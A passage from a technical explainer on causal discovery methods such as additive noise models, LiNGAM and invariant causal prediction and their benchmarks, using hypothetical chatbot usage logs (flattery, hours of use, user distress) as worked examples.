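3. Regress X on Y and test whether those residuals are independent of Y.
4. If exactly one direction passes, choose it. If both pass or neither does, abstain.

Hoyer and colleagues tried this method on eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. The model in which an eruption's duration causes the wait for the next one passed (p = 0.5), and the reverse model failed (p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹). They then paired each wait with the duration of the eruption after it. Both directions failed, so the method did not choose one.

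Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf's main simulation of whole-number data used 1,000 random additive noise models with 1,000 observations each. The test found the right direction for 89.9% of the models and gave no answer for the rest. On 1,000 real records of abalone, a shellfish, it correctly found that sex affects shell length. But the data fitted the model only approximately, and as the sample grew towards 4,177 records, the test began to reject the correct direction as well. On a company's millions of chat logs, the strict test would probably reject both directions nearly every time.

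Many implementations compare the two directions instead of testing each separately. Mooij and colleagues assume that exactly one direction fits, measure how strongly the residuals depend on the input in each, and choose the direction with the weaker dependence. They do this partly because errors in the fitted curve can themselves make residuals depend on the input, and they knew of no theory for setting a threshold that allows for this. Their version abstains only on an exact tie, so it chooses a direction even when both models are badly wrong. On real pairs of variables with known causal directions, one of the best versions was right about 63% of the time.

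### Distributions and descriptions

Information-geometric causal inference, which Mooij and colleagues also review, infers direction when there is little or no noise. It assumes that Y is an invertible function of X and that the distribution of X is unrelated to the slope of that function, so values of Y concentrate where the slope is small. For example, if X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y = X², half of the Y values fall below 0.25. The usual rule is to rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1 and treat the more evenly spread one as the cause.

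This method looks like a poor match for usage logs. One version divides differences in Y by differences in X, which is impossible when values repeat, as counts and ratings often do. Rescaling also makes the scale for hours depend on the single heaviest user, which squeezes everyone else towards zero. The method would then tend to identify a more evenly spread rating as the cause of hours, whether or not it was.

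Compression-based methods choose the direction that gives the shorter total description of the data. In the worked example, the forward description needs four equal probabilities and one rule, "add a coin flip". The reverse needs unequal probabilities and special rules at both ends. The ideal measure, the length of the shortest possible computer program, cannot be computed in general, so researchers use approximations. In *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025) fit neural networks in both directions. For each direction, they add a measure of how badly the network predicts the data to a measure of how far training moved its distribution over weights from a simple starting point. This method covers more kinds of mechanism than additive-noise methods do. But it assumes there is no hidden common cause, so it treats any dependence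 between two variables as one causing the other and picks the direction with the smaller total.

### Yes/no answers, ratings and counts

For yes/no outcomes, the strict test normally can't identify a direction. If distress can only be 0 or 1, adding noise to a function that changes with use would produce at least three values, so ordinary addition allows only relationships without noise. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf also define a version in which values wrap around (1 + 1 = 0), so that noise flips the answer. The noise must be equally likely to flip a yes or a no, which requires the distress rates of heavy users and other users to add up to 100%. In the survey of 1,000 users, neither direction meets this requirement. The distress rates were 30% and 15%, which add up to 45%. In reverse, 33% of distressed users and 17% of the others were heavy users, which adds up to 50%.

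Bounded ratings can produce a clear but wrong answer. Suppose use causes distress, and levels of use from 0 to 4 have probabilities 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Distress equals use minus a coin flip (0 or 1), but the questionnaire only runs from 0 to 3, so it records −1 as 0 and 4 as 3. Users at level 0 then always score 0 and users at level 4 always score 3, while everyone else has two possible scores, so the true direction fails the test. In reverse, every distress score comes with two equally likely levels of use, the same number or one higher, so the test result is that distress causes use. This is the worked example with the variables swapped. In an unlimited sample, the error requires these exact proportions, but a small sample would not reveal slight departures from them. With larger departures, neither direction fits and the test gives no answer.

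Counts can also mislead the test. Suppose the number of messages people send each week follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events, with an average of 50, and each message has a 10% chance of a failed reply. More messages cause more failures, but the scatter in failures also grows with the number of messages, so the additive model does not fit in the true direction. It fits perfectly in reverse, because messages equal failures plus successes, and failures and successes are independent in a Poisson model. The test would indicate that failures cause messages, and the fitted model would predict that fixing every failure reduces average weekly messages from 50 to 45.

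Real counts have heavier tails than this, because some people send 5 messages a week and others 500. A user with many failures is then probably a heavy user who also has many successes. The reverse direction therefore fails too, and with enough data the strict test abstains. Taking logarithms can help if noise multiplies the effect instead of adding to it, but if the logged variables are Gaussian and linearly related, both directions fit. Another option is a location-scale model, which lets the spread of the noise vary with the cause. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) lists it among four classes of model with known identifiability results. It would not identify the direction in the Poisson example, because the true direction would fit approximately for large counts but the reverse would still fit too.

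### Totals summed over time

Analysts often add up a user's activity over a week or a month. If daily distress depends on the *square* of daily hours, total hours don't determine the expected effect. Two days of two hours each contribute 4 + 4 = 8, while a day of none and a day of four contribute 0 + 16 = 16, although both pairs total four hours. Luo, Sun and Zhang (2026) derive the general condition for measurements that pool many cells in *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data*. Sums and averages are guaranteed to preserve an additive noise model only if the underlying relationship is a straight line. If it is a curve, the strict test will usually reject both directions.

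Linear relationships have a different problem, because LiNGAM needs non-Gaussian data and the sum of many independent days approaches a Gaussian. The longer the period, the better both directions fit. Lasting differences between users would slow this down, but those differences may themselves have hidden causes. And if use affects the next day's distress, which affects use the day after, the weekly totals of use and distress influence each other. The method could then return a single arrow, which would capture at most one of the two effects.

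### Noisy scores and hidden traits

Researchers increasingly use a language model to rate how distressed or dependent a user seems. If the ratings measure the *effect* and their errors are independent of everything else, the errors become part of the noise. But if the ratings measure the cause, their errors make the residuals depend on the measured cause, so LiNGAM will generally fail to find the right direction, as Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017) show in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*.

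The worked example shows how rating errors could reverse the inferred direction. Suppose true dependence on the chatbot is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and sets weekly hours to the same number, while a rating model overstates dependence by one point half the time. The rating then equals hours plus a random 0 or 1, so the test indicates that hours cause dependence. If hours also had their own noise, the test would normally reject both directions. A rating model's errors may also be larger for ambiguous messages. The same misreading may also affect two ratings of a conversation, which makes it a hidden common cause of both.

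Hidden traits of users raise the same mathematical problem. *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error* (2022) proves a correspondence between linear models with mismeasured variables and linear models with hidden ones. Suppose loneliness is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, AI use equals loneliness, and distress equals loneliness plus a coin flip. The data match the table above exactly, so the test indicates that use causes distress, although capping use would not reduce anyone's distress. If distress tracked loneliness exactly and use were noisy, the test would indicate that distress causes use. More realistically, both would be noisy and neither direction would pass the strict test, but a version that compares scores would still choose one.

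Some extensions of LiNGAM allow for hidden causes. *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding* (2024) describes one that gives no direction for a pair with a hidden common cause, and another that can estimate the direction and size of the effect between two variables with one hidden variable. *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) measures the dependence remaining among the noise terms and treats it as a sign of confounding. All of these methods require linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, conditions that few log variables clearly satisfy. For the general methods, Mooij and colleagues found that some could still tell X→Y from Y→X fairly well after a hidden common cause was added to simulated data. But they do not claim that the methods can tell an effect of X on Y from a hidden common cause alone, which a company would need to know before capping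 anyone's hours.

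## Inferring direction from relations that stay stable across settings

Noise-based methods look for causal direction within one dataset. Other methods compare several environments, which are settings such as model versions, regions or periods in which some mechanisms may differ while others stay the same. Suppose flattery from a chatbot makes some people distressed. If a new version flatters more often, people may well still respond to flattery as they did before. The chance of distress after a flattering chat would then be the same in both versions, even though the number of flattering chats differs.

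An outcome Y's dependence on its full set of direct causes generally stays the same when other parts of the system change. Such changes alter how often each combination of causes occurs, but not the function or the noise in the equation for Y. P(Y | direct causes) is therefore the same in every environment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, note that this property of causal models was already well known. Their contribution was to search for stable relations and infer causes from them.

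### Three versions that flatter at different rates

Suppose a company randomly assigns users to three versions of a chatbot, and each user has one chat. The versions flatter in 10%, 30% and 50% of chats. In every version, distress follows 20% of flattering chats and 10% of the others.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with flattery | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Distress after a flattering chat | 20% | 20% | 20% |
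| Distress after any other chat | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Distress overall | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Distressed users who had been flattered | 18% | 46% | 67% |

Of every 1,000 users of version A, 100 are flattered and 20 of those become distressed, while 90 of the other 900 become distressed, so 20 of the 110 distressed users (18%) had been flattered. The forward relation, from flattery to distress, is the same in all three versions, but the backward relation, the share of distressed users who had been flattered, rises from 18% to 46% to 67%. If users' distress had instead caused the flattery, random assignment would have kept the overall distress rate about the same in every version.

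With one candidate cause, this is the chain pattern from the earlier A/B test.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues' method, invariant causal prediction, extends this reasoning to any number of candidate causes:

1. Choose an outcome, a list of candidate causes and at least two environments.
2. Take every set of candidates, including the empty set, and test whether the outcome's relation to that set is the same in every environment.
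3. Keep the sets that pass, meaning those that the test does not reject.
4. Report the candidates that appear in every passing set. If no set passes, report nothing.

For the empty set, step 2 compares the overall distress rates of 11%, 13% and 15%, so it fails if there is enough data. Flattery alone passes. A second candidate could be clicks on a helpline link. If distressed users click more often than others, at rates that don't depend on the version, then clicks alone fail, because a click is stronger evidence of distress in a version where distress is more common. Flattery and clicks together pass. Flattery is the only candidate in both passing sets, so the method returns flattery and leaves out clicks, which are an effect of distress.

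If S* is the set of true direct causes, Ŝ is the set that the method reports, and α is the significance level of the tests, then

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

At the usual 5% level, the method therefore has at most a 5% chance of reporting any false cause. The set of true causes has at least a 95% chance of passing its test, and when it passes, intersecting it with other sets can remove candidates but can't add false ones. Thirteen candidates form 8,192 sets, but the analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because the guarantee depends only on the test of the true set. The guarantee doesn't require faithfulness, but it does require a valid test and environments that change neither how the outcome responds to its causes nor the distribution of its unmeasured causes.

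The method often returns an empty set of causes, which can't contain a false one. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so the intersection is empty. The same happens when the sample is too small to show that the overall rates differ. By the standard formula, detecting a difference between overall rates of 11% and 15% with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 1,100 chats per version. If the two versions flattered in 10% and 12% of chats, the overall rates would be 11% and 11.2%, and the same test would need nearly 390,000 chats per version. Still, returning an empty set seems a better way to fail than PC's, which returned distress as a cause of use in a similar situation.

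Peters and colleagues compared the method with several others in 100 simulated scenarios. The method kept its rate of false selections within the intended 5%, while each of the others reached 40% or more in some scenarios. But it was the most likely to recover the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, while LiNGAM was the most likely in 54.

### When each version attracts different users

Suppose now that people choose their version, and lonely people prefer the more flattering ones. Each version flatters lonely users as often as others. Among lonely users, 30% become distressed after a flattering chat and 20% after any other chat. Among everyone else, the figures are 15% and 5%. Flattery therefore raises the rate of distress by 10 percentage points in both groups.

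| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely users | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Distress after a flattering chat | 20% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Distress after any other chat | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Distress overall | 11% | 15.5% | 20% |

The forward relation now shifts too, because the later versions have lonelier users. With enough data, the method rejects both the empty set and flattery alone, even though flattery is a true cause, so it reports no causes. This result is not evidence that flattery is harmless. Chat logs rarely record loneliness, but if the data included it, flattery and loneliness together would pass and every smaller set would fail, so the method would report both.

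User selection can also produce a false cause. Suppose loneliness causes distress and makes people more likely to join an online forum about companion chatbots, and forum members are more likely to choose the newest version. Neither the forum nor the version affects anyone's distress. Distress is more common among users of the newest version because more of them are lonely, but among forum members it is equally common in every version, and the same is true among non-members. Forum membership therefore passes and the empty set fails, so the method wrongly identifies joining the forum as a cause of distress. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because loneliness, an unmeasured cause of distress, differs between the environments.

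Random assignment prevents this error. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, every variable the method returns is a direct or indirect cause of the outcome, even when there are hidden variables, provided that faithfulness holds and no variable under study affects which environment a person is in. Suppose the version affects flattery, flattery affects hours of use, and hours affect distress, while hidden loneliness affects both hours and distress. The method then returns flattery but misses hours, the direct cause. A company that wants to reduce distress could still do so by changing flattery.

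### Environments in deployment data

Model versions are the obvious environments in a deployment log. The analyst needs to know which users had which version but not what an update changed, which is useful to outsiders. But the version must affect the outcome only through candidate causes that the analyst has measured. If a new version is also warmer, and warmth affects distress but isn't recorded in the log, distress will differ between versions even among equally flattered users. With enough data, the method will then reject every set of candidates and identify no causes. The earlier calculation, which divided the version's effect on distress by its effect on hours, would instead have given a wrong number.

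Peters and colleagues also describe a partial remedy. An analyst who believes that at most one version affected distress directly, but doesn't know which, can let a set pass if it is stable across all but one of the versions. This makes it easier for sets to pass, so the final report is more likely to be empty.

Updates also tend to change many things at once. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, studied a comparable problem with 71 types of corporate action at 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. For the median type, 89% of occurrences fell in the same quarter as another action by the same company, and nobody can separate the effects of actions that always occur together. They also found that a simple comparison needed about 752 occurrences for an 80% chance of detecting an artificial effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, and 40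 of the 71 types had fewer. A developer may release only a handful of major versions in a year, and if flattery and warmth always rise together in those versions, even data from millions of users can't separate their effects.

Regions offer more variety, but they differ in language, access to mental health care and how readily people admit to distress, all of which can affect reported distress directly. Dates have similar problems, since exams, holidays and news events affect people's moods and the user base changes from month to month, which also complicates studies that treat a release date as a natural experiment.

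A staged rollout, in which a company gives an update to some accounts before others, is probably the best option. Both groups use the product in the same weeks, and if the company picks the early accounts at random, the two groups should contain similar people. If it starts with volunteers or paying customers, user selection is a problem again.

An analyst can also create environments by splitting a single dataset on something the outcome cannot affect, such as the month a user signed up. Splitting on whether the user later cancelled would be invalid, because distress may lead people to cancel. Peters and colleagues tried this with records of 4,739 American school pupils. They compared pupils who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college with those who lived further away, and looked for causes of earning a bachelor's degree. Of the 8,192 possible sets of causes, 1,565 passed. They found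 two significant effects, a positive one for test scores and a negative one for having a father without a college degree. Both are plausible, but nobody could check them. Families that value education may also choose to live near colleges, which would be another form of user selection.

### Too few environments, or too similar

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, works out exactly which sets pass when the environments vary enough. They are the sets that contain every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects. Other non-causes may be present as well. Two conditions have to hold, and either can fail without the other:

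- Each direct cause must shift in some environment, in a way that other causes don't mask. Otherwise sets that omit it can pass.
- For each effect of the outcome, some environment must change a mechanism that leads from the outcome to that effect. Otherwise sets that include it can pass.

Flattery and helpline clicks passed the test as a pair because no version changed how distress leads to clicks. If one version had moved the link to a more prominent place, the pair would have failed.

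Invariant causal prediction removes such non-causes by keeping only the variables that appear in every stable set, but often no variables remain. Newer methods often avoid empty answers by choosing one stable set or model, for example one that also predicts well. Clicks help to predict distress, so such a method could select them as a cause when they are an effect. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, warn that six existing methods can include non-causes when the environments differ too little. They propose one procedure for data with enough variety and another for data without it. For each candidate variable, the second procedure searches for the most stable set that omits it. If even that set is clearly unstable, the candidate must be a cause. This procedure limits false discoveries as invariant causal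 prediction does, but without testing every set.

A larger doubt is whether a relation that has been stable so far will remain stable. In the discussion published with the 2016 paper, the statistician Philip Dawid uses one of its examples to show that two sets of predictors can be stable in every environment observed, although only one would remain stable under a new intervention, and the existing data don't show which. The next model version might be such an intervention. Nastl and Hardt have tested whether causal predictors carry over better to new settings.

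Very large differences between environments also cause problems. Suppose version A never flatters and version C always does. A has no flattering chats to compare with those in C, so the relation between flattery and distress passes the stability test by default. If distress is more common under C, the method reports flattery as a cause, even if the real reason is that C is colder or gives worse advice. Because flattery and version coincide exactly, the method loses its usual protection against the version's direct effects on distress.

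Less extreme differences can still make the statistical test unreliable. In Patel's simulations with linear relationships, two natural test designs wrongly rejected the true set of causes in 49% and 100% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. Patel's preferred design had error rates of 6% to 9% across three kinds of relationship. If a test rejects that set, the sets that pass may all include a variable that isn't a cause, which would then appear in their intersection. In a separate simulation with 1,000 candidates and 1,000 observations, the intersection contained 0.38 false causes on average.

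Tests can also be too lenient. The faster of the two tests in the 2016 paper fits a single line to the data from all environments and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each. Zhang and colleagues construct a case where the outcome's slope on a non-cause is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, yet the residuals from the pooled line have identical distributions. The non-cause and the true cause both pass the test. Because these two sets share no variables, the method identifies no causes, however large the sample.

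### Hidden confounding and change over time

Comparing environments can help with hidden confounding if the confounding itself stays constant. Let L be loneliness and Z be other reasons for using a chatbot, independent of each other, and suppose

$$\text{use} = L + Z, \qquad \text{distress} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{use} + L$$

Suppose L has variance 1 in two environments, while Z has variance 1 in the first and 3 in the second. The variance of use is then 2 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and its covariance with distress is 2 and 3. Ordinary regression gives slopes of 1 and 0.75, both too high because of confounding. But loneliness adds the same amount to the covariance in each environment, so its contribution cancels when we subtract. The change in covariance divided by the change in variance is 1/2, the true effect. If loneliness were the only link between use and distress, or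 if distress caused use, the covariance would not change and the ratio would be zero. The ratio therefore distinguishes these cases from one in which use causes distress, which the noise-based methods could not do reliably.

The backShift method applies this idea to whole systems of linear equations. As *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains, it compares covariance matrices across environments, which removes constant confounding, and it requires shifts that vary enough. Peters and colleagues suggest a more general version of their test. The unexplained part of the outcome must still have the same distribution in every environment, but it need not be independent of the causes. This version tolerates hidden confounding and even feedback between use and distress. However, ordinary regression can no longer find the coefficients, so the analyst may have to search many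 possible values, which quickly becomes impractical as candidates are added.

These extensions don't solve the problem of user selection. Suppose use has no effect on distress, Z has variance 1 in both environments, and the second version attracts people whose loneliness varies more, with variance 2 instead of 1. The variance of use rises from 2 to 3, and its covariance with distress rises from 1 to 2. Both increase by 1, so the ratio of the changes is 1, and the analyst would report a strong effect that doesn't exist.

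Other extensions use gradual change. Jonnalagedda and colleagues list several methods for data whose mechanisms drift, including one by Huang and colleagues from 2020 that treats time as an additional variable. It infers direction from the principle that separate mechanisms should change independently. In the three-version example, the flattery rate changes while the response to flattery doesn't. The overall distress rate and the share of distressed users who had been flattered rise together, which would be an unlikely coincidence if distress came first. In a real deployment, the flattery rate and the response to flattery might also change together, for instance if a developer made the model more flattering in the same month that its marketing attracted lonelier people.

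Recent theory shows how fewer environments can reveal much more of the causal structure. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (2026) proves that two auxiliary environments are enough to infer an entire causal graph, for arbitrary nonlinear relationships without cycles. But the proof assumes that *every* mechanism stays the same across environments, whereas invariant causal prediction assumes this only for the outcome's mechanism. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* makes the same assumption as the proof and takes its real-world examples from experiments that perturb genes. A new model version fits this assumption poorly because it changes the mechanism that turns users' messages into replies.

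### Uses on platform data

Work on platforms in 2025 and 2026 has mostly used stability to improve predictions, not to infer causal direction. *Invariant Deep Uplift Modeling for Incentive Assignment in Online Marketing* looks for factors that affect customers' responses to discounts and coupons in the same way as the customer base changes with time and place. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) combines real data on users and videos with simulated clicks, and adds a feature that predicts clicks during training but doesn't cause them. A standard recommender became less accurate when that feature's link to users changed. The paper's own method increased listener engagement in an online A/B test, which is good evidence that the method is useful but doesn't show that it identified the right causes.

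*Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) applies invariant causal prediction to correlations between clinical variables elicited from language models. Its environments are descriptions of different patient populations. A relation that stays stable across these descriptions tells us about the model's associations, and only indirectly about patients.

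The closest application to AI usage logs is *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), which estimates the effect of a model's quality from variation within versions instead of comparing versions. This should reduce bias from different people choosing different versions, although people can still change how they use a version over time. The paper tested its estimator on synthetic data in which quality affected how many days people were active but not how many prompts they sent. The estimator detected the effect on active days (p < 0.001) and found no significant effect on prompts (p = 0.29). However, it also found a significant effect of future quality, which cannot influence what people do now. Quality moved steadily in one direction in the synthetic data, so current and future quality had a correlation of 0.97 and the estimator could not separate them. Real logs would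 have the same problem if quality improved steadily during the study period.

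## Tests of these methods where the answer is known

Each of these methods is proven to find the right arrows if its assumptions hold and the sample is large enough. The proofs don't show how often real data meet the assumptions, or how badly the methods do when they don't. Researchers measure that by running the methods on data whose causal graph they already know, because they wrote the simulation, built the apparatus or asked experts.

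### Simulated data and the choice of units

In a typical simulation, researchers draw a random graph and random effect sizes, generate data from them, and run a method on the data. They then count the links they would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the method's output into the true graph. NOTEARS, a method from 2018, did very well by this measure. It looks for the set of linear equations, without cycles, that predicts the variables with the smallest total squared error.

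In 2021, Reisach and colleagues traced much of this success to a regularity in the simulations. A variable inherits variation from its causes and adds noise of its own, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. They used this pattern to build a deliberately simple method, which Kugler and colleagues describe as sorting the variables by variance, then regressing each one on those before it.

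A small example shows why NOTEARS benefits too. Suppose hours of chatbot use have variance 1, and distress equals use plus independent noise of variance 1, so its variance is 2. The total error for a direction is the variance of the supposed cause plus the variance in the supposed effect that the cause leaves unexplained.

| How the data record use | Error if use causes distress | Error if distress causes use |
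|---|---|---|
| In hours | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + ½ = 2.5 |
| In minutes | 3,600 + 1 = 3,601 | 2 + 1,800 = 1,802 |
| Both variables rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + ½ = 1.5 | 1 + ½ = 1.5 |

A method that picks the direction with the smaller total gets it right if the log records hours, gets it wrong if the log records minutes, and can't choose if the analyst standardises both variables. Comparing totals is valid if every noise term has the same variance. That might be roughly true of a row of identical sensors, but hours, message counts and questionnaire scores have different units.

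Yi, He and colleagues (2025) measured the damage in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, which compares twelve methods under eight violations of their assumptions. The table gives the average number of wrong links in some of their linear simulations, which had 10 variables (45 possible links) and 2,000 observations each.

| Method | Original data | Standardised | Hidden common causes | Measurement error | Nonlinear effects |
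|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 25.6 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| PC | 12.4 | 12.4 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 17.1 |
| Variance sorting | 11.2 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 19.6 | 15.6 |
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 18.0 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 19.0 |

NOTEARS was nearly perfect before the data were standardised, but afterwards it did worse than PC, which uses correlations and so doesn't depend on the variables' units. Sorting variables by variance did worse than a random graph after standardising.

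Yi and colleagues conclude that NOTEARS and its relatives are robust to most violations other than a change of scale. That exception seems to undermine much of their conclusion, because the columns for hidden causes and measurement error come from unstandardised data. NOTEARS could still use the variances there, so its 8.5 errors with hidden causes are weak evidence of how it would perform with hidden causes in a log. The researchers also gave every method an advantage by choosing the settings that worked best for each dataset, which an analyst who doesn't know the true graph can't do. They gave PC a further advantage by assuming that any link it left undirected had the right direction.

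Standardising doesn't remove every such pattern. A later rule from Reisach and colleagues sorts variables by how well the others predict them, which doesn't depend on their units. In the same simulations, this rule scored 32.4 and PC scored 40.9 on a measure that counts the interventions a graph would get wrong, so lower is better. Both scores were the same with or without standardising. A good result on standardised synthetic data can therefore still come from how the researchers generated the data.

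Rankings also depend on less obvious choices. In the nonlinear simulations, an additive-noise method called CAM made 4.7 errors when the curves came from a family that suits it and 12.4 when small neural networks generated them. Kugler and colleagues give a similar case with 50 variables, where the effects are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian, as LiNGAM assumes. A search method called FLOP, designed to identify only the Markov equivalence class, still beat LiNGAM on random graphs. Random graphs contain many colliders, so the equivalence classes were small and left few arrows for FLOP to guess. On simple chains, which have no colliders, FLOP found the links but oriented them at random, and LiNGAM did better. An analyst who saw only the random-graph results would probably choose the wrong method for data with few colliders. Kugler and colleagues argue that a benchmark's design implicitly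 determines which conditions matter and what counts as success.

### Weak effects and neural networks

Newer methods use neural networks to represent curved effects. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on the same simulated datasets and tuned each in the same way. On graphs with 10 variables, the methods' F1 scores were between 0.52 and 0.61. F1 penalizes both missed and false links, and equals 1 for a perfect answer. DiBS scored highest on these graphs but lowest on graphs with 30 variables, at 0.23. Increasing the sample to 8,000 observations did not consistently improve the scores, and DiBS stopped improving at around 800.

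These methods could fail because they search badly, their networks fit badly, or the data contain too little information. To separate these explanations, the researchers built an impractical method that does not search. For datasets with five variables, it trained separate networks for each variable with each possible set of causes, then scored all 29,281 possible graphs. The networks had the same form as those that generated the data. The method recovered the right equivalence class for 34 of 90 datasets with 2,500 observations and for 35 with 8,000. On average, nearly a quarter of the links were wrong.

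Olko and colleagues attribute the methods' errors to weak dependences. For each dataset, they estimated the strength of the weakest dependence implied by the graph, which is the threshold λ in strong faithfulness. Datasets with a low λ needed more observations, and across 90 larger datasets λ had a rank correlation of −0.46 with the four methods' average error. This is decent evidence that weak dependences matter, but it leaves most of the variation in error unexplained. The number of links in the graph may also account for some of the correlation, since more links create more opportunities for both weak dependences and mistakes.

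Yi and colleagues' results fit this explanation only partly. When they made direct effects cancel exactly, which clearly violates faithfulness, NOTEARS's errors rose only from 1.5 to 2.7. But NOTEARS could use the variances in those data. A method that cannot use them has to rely on the dependences, and weak ones are hard to detect.

### Pairs of real variables

Testing these methods on real data requires knowing the causal direction from another source. Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, biology and economics. One pair is the altitude of weather stations and their average temperature. Altitude affects temperature, but warming a station would not change its altitude. The 63% accuracy mentioned earlier, for one of the best additive-noise methods, comes from these pairs and has a margin of 10 percentage points either way. The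 lower end of that range is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Mooij and colleagues said they would need more pairs for statistically significant conclusions.

The collection has since grown to 108 pairs, and Tran and colleagues used the 99 in which both variables are single continuous numbers. Their compression method, COMIC, was right for 87% of them. Another compression method, based on quantile regression, reached 77%. Two additive-noise methods reached 62% and 52%, so the improvement since Mooij and colleagues' study has come from allowing more kinds of mechanism rather than from better tests for additive noise. COMIC was also right more often when its confidence was higher, which would help an analyst who is willing to leave some pairs undecided.

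The 87% deserves some caution because sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way, and more if related pairs count as less than one each. Accuracy also depends on the network's size, falling to 78% with 100 hidden units instead of 20, and to 64% with 500. One of the alternatives scored 91%, so Tran and colleagues didn't just report their best variant. But the pairs have been public for years, and researchers who develop methods for them can see which ideas score well.

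The additive-noise method that scored 62% on the real pairs did much worse on one set of 100 simulated pairs from Tran and colleagues, in which noise multiplied the effect instead of adding to it. It was right for only 1% of these. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the method must have detected a clear asymmetry and inferred the wrong direction from it. The same kind of error occurred in the earlier example with failed replies, where the scatter in failures grew with the number of messages. If the noise in chatbot use or its effects grows with the amount of use, an additive-noise method could be wrong nearly every time, and agreement between a hundred similar datasets would not show that its answer was right.

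COMIC identified the correct causal direction in 93% of simulated pairs with a hidden common cause. But in every pair one variable also affected the other, so the method only had to identify the direction. The test included no pairs related only through a hidden cause, as heavy use and distress would be if loneliness alone explained both. The real pairs have a similar limitation, because Mooij and colleagues set aside confounding, selection bias and feedback when they framed the task, and all three could be present in a log.

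### Physical test rigs

The Causal Chambers, which Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann presented in 2025, are two computer-controlled devices: a small wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors, and a tunnel with a light source, polarising filters and light sensors. The builders know from the physics which settings affect which readings, and they can check a causal link by changing a setting. As Olko and colleagues point out, the chambers provide data from a real physical system whose causal graph is known.

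Faltenbacher and colleagues report that several causal discovery algorithms performed poorly on these rigs. They also mention a study of floods in which PC-based methods missed some key hydrological mechanisms even with very large samples. The failures on the rigs are harder to excuse than most because the rigs have no users who select themselves into the data, and their designers know the true graph. A usage log is likely to be a harder case, although we can't infer from a poor result on light sensors which mistakes a method would make about people.

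### Prediction in new settings

Invariant causal prediction suggests another test, which doesn't require knowing the true graph. If the relation between an outcome and its causes is stable, a model that predicts the outcome only from its causes should transfer better to a new setting than a model that uses all the variables. Nastl and Hardt tried this in 2024 on 16 datasets, each with several settings, in areas such as health, employment and education. Models that used only the causes selected by PC, FCI or invariant causal prediction did not transfer better than models that used all the available variables.

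This is a good reason not to use causal discovery to improve predictions. It is weaker evidence that the selected causes were wrong, because an effect of the outcome can predict it very well even if the relation between them shifts. In the earlier example of chatbot versions, distress follows 20% of flattering chats and 10% of others. Suppose that half of distressed users click a helpline link, compared with 5% of other users. In version A, where 11% of users are distressed, 55% of those who click are distressed. In version C, where 15% of users are distressed, 64% of those who click are. Clicks still predict distress far better than flattery does, even though only the relation between clicks and distress changed between versions. But clicks would be useless to a company that wanted to reduce distress, since removing the link would help nobody.

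### Rare, dated events

Of these tests, CauFin, a benchmark by Jonnalagedda and colleagues, most resembles a record of AI incidents and releases. It covers 31 quarters of data on the 2,901 US companies mentioned earlier. Companies must file a notice when they do something important, such as buying another firm, taking on debt or replacing a director. The researchers sorted these notices into 71 types of action, each of which a company either took or didn't take in a given quarter. The outcomes are 11 items from financial statements, such as revenue, current liabilities and cash flow.

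No one can rerun the economy to find the true graph, so three annotators used a written rubric to judge each of the 781 pairs of action and outcome, without seeing the data. They labeled a pair direct if they judged that the action changes the outcome by a route that doesn't pass through any other recorded variable. After a financial expert helped settle disagreements, 222 pairs were labeled direct, 429 not direct, and 130 uncertain. The uncertain pairs were left out of the scoring, which left 651.

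Each method gives every action-outcome pair a score. For each action, the researchers compare the score of each direct outcome with the score of each not-direct outcome. An action with two direct outcomes and three not-direct ones yields six comparisons, and a method that scores the direct outcome higher in four of them gets 4/6, or 0.67. There are 869 comparisons across all actions. The share in which the direct outcome scores higher is the within-action AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing. Comparing outcomes of the *same* action matters because common actions produce stronger statistical evidence whether or not their effects are direct.

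The main figures are in the second column below. Cross-correlation measures how strongly an action correlates with an outcome one to four quarters later.

| Method | Within action | Gain over shifted dates | After removing outcome differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| LiNGAM for repeated measurements | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ (PC for time series) | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
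| Granger test (does the past of one variable help predict another?) | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
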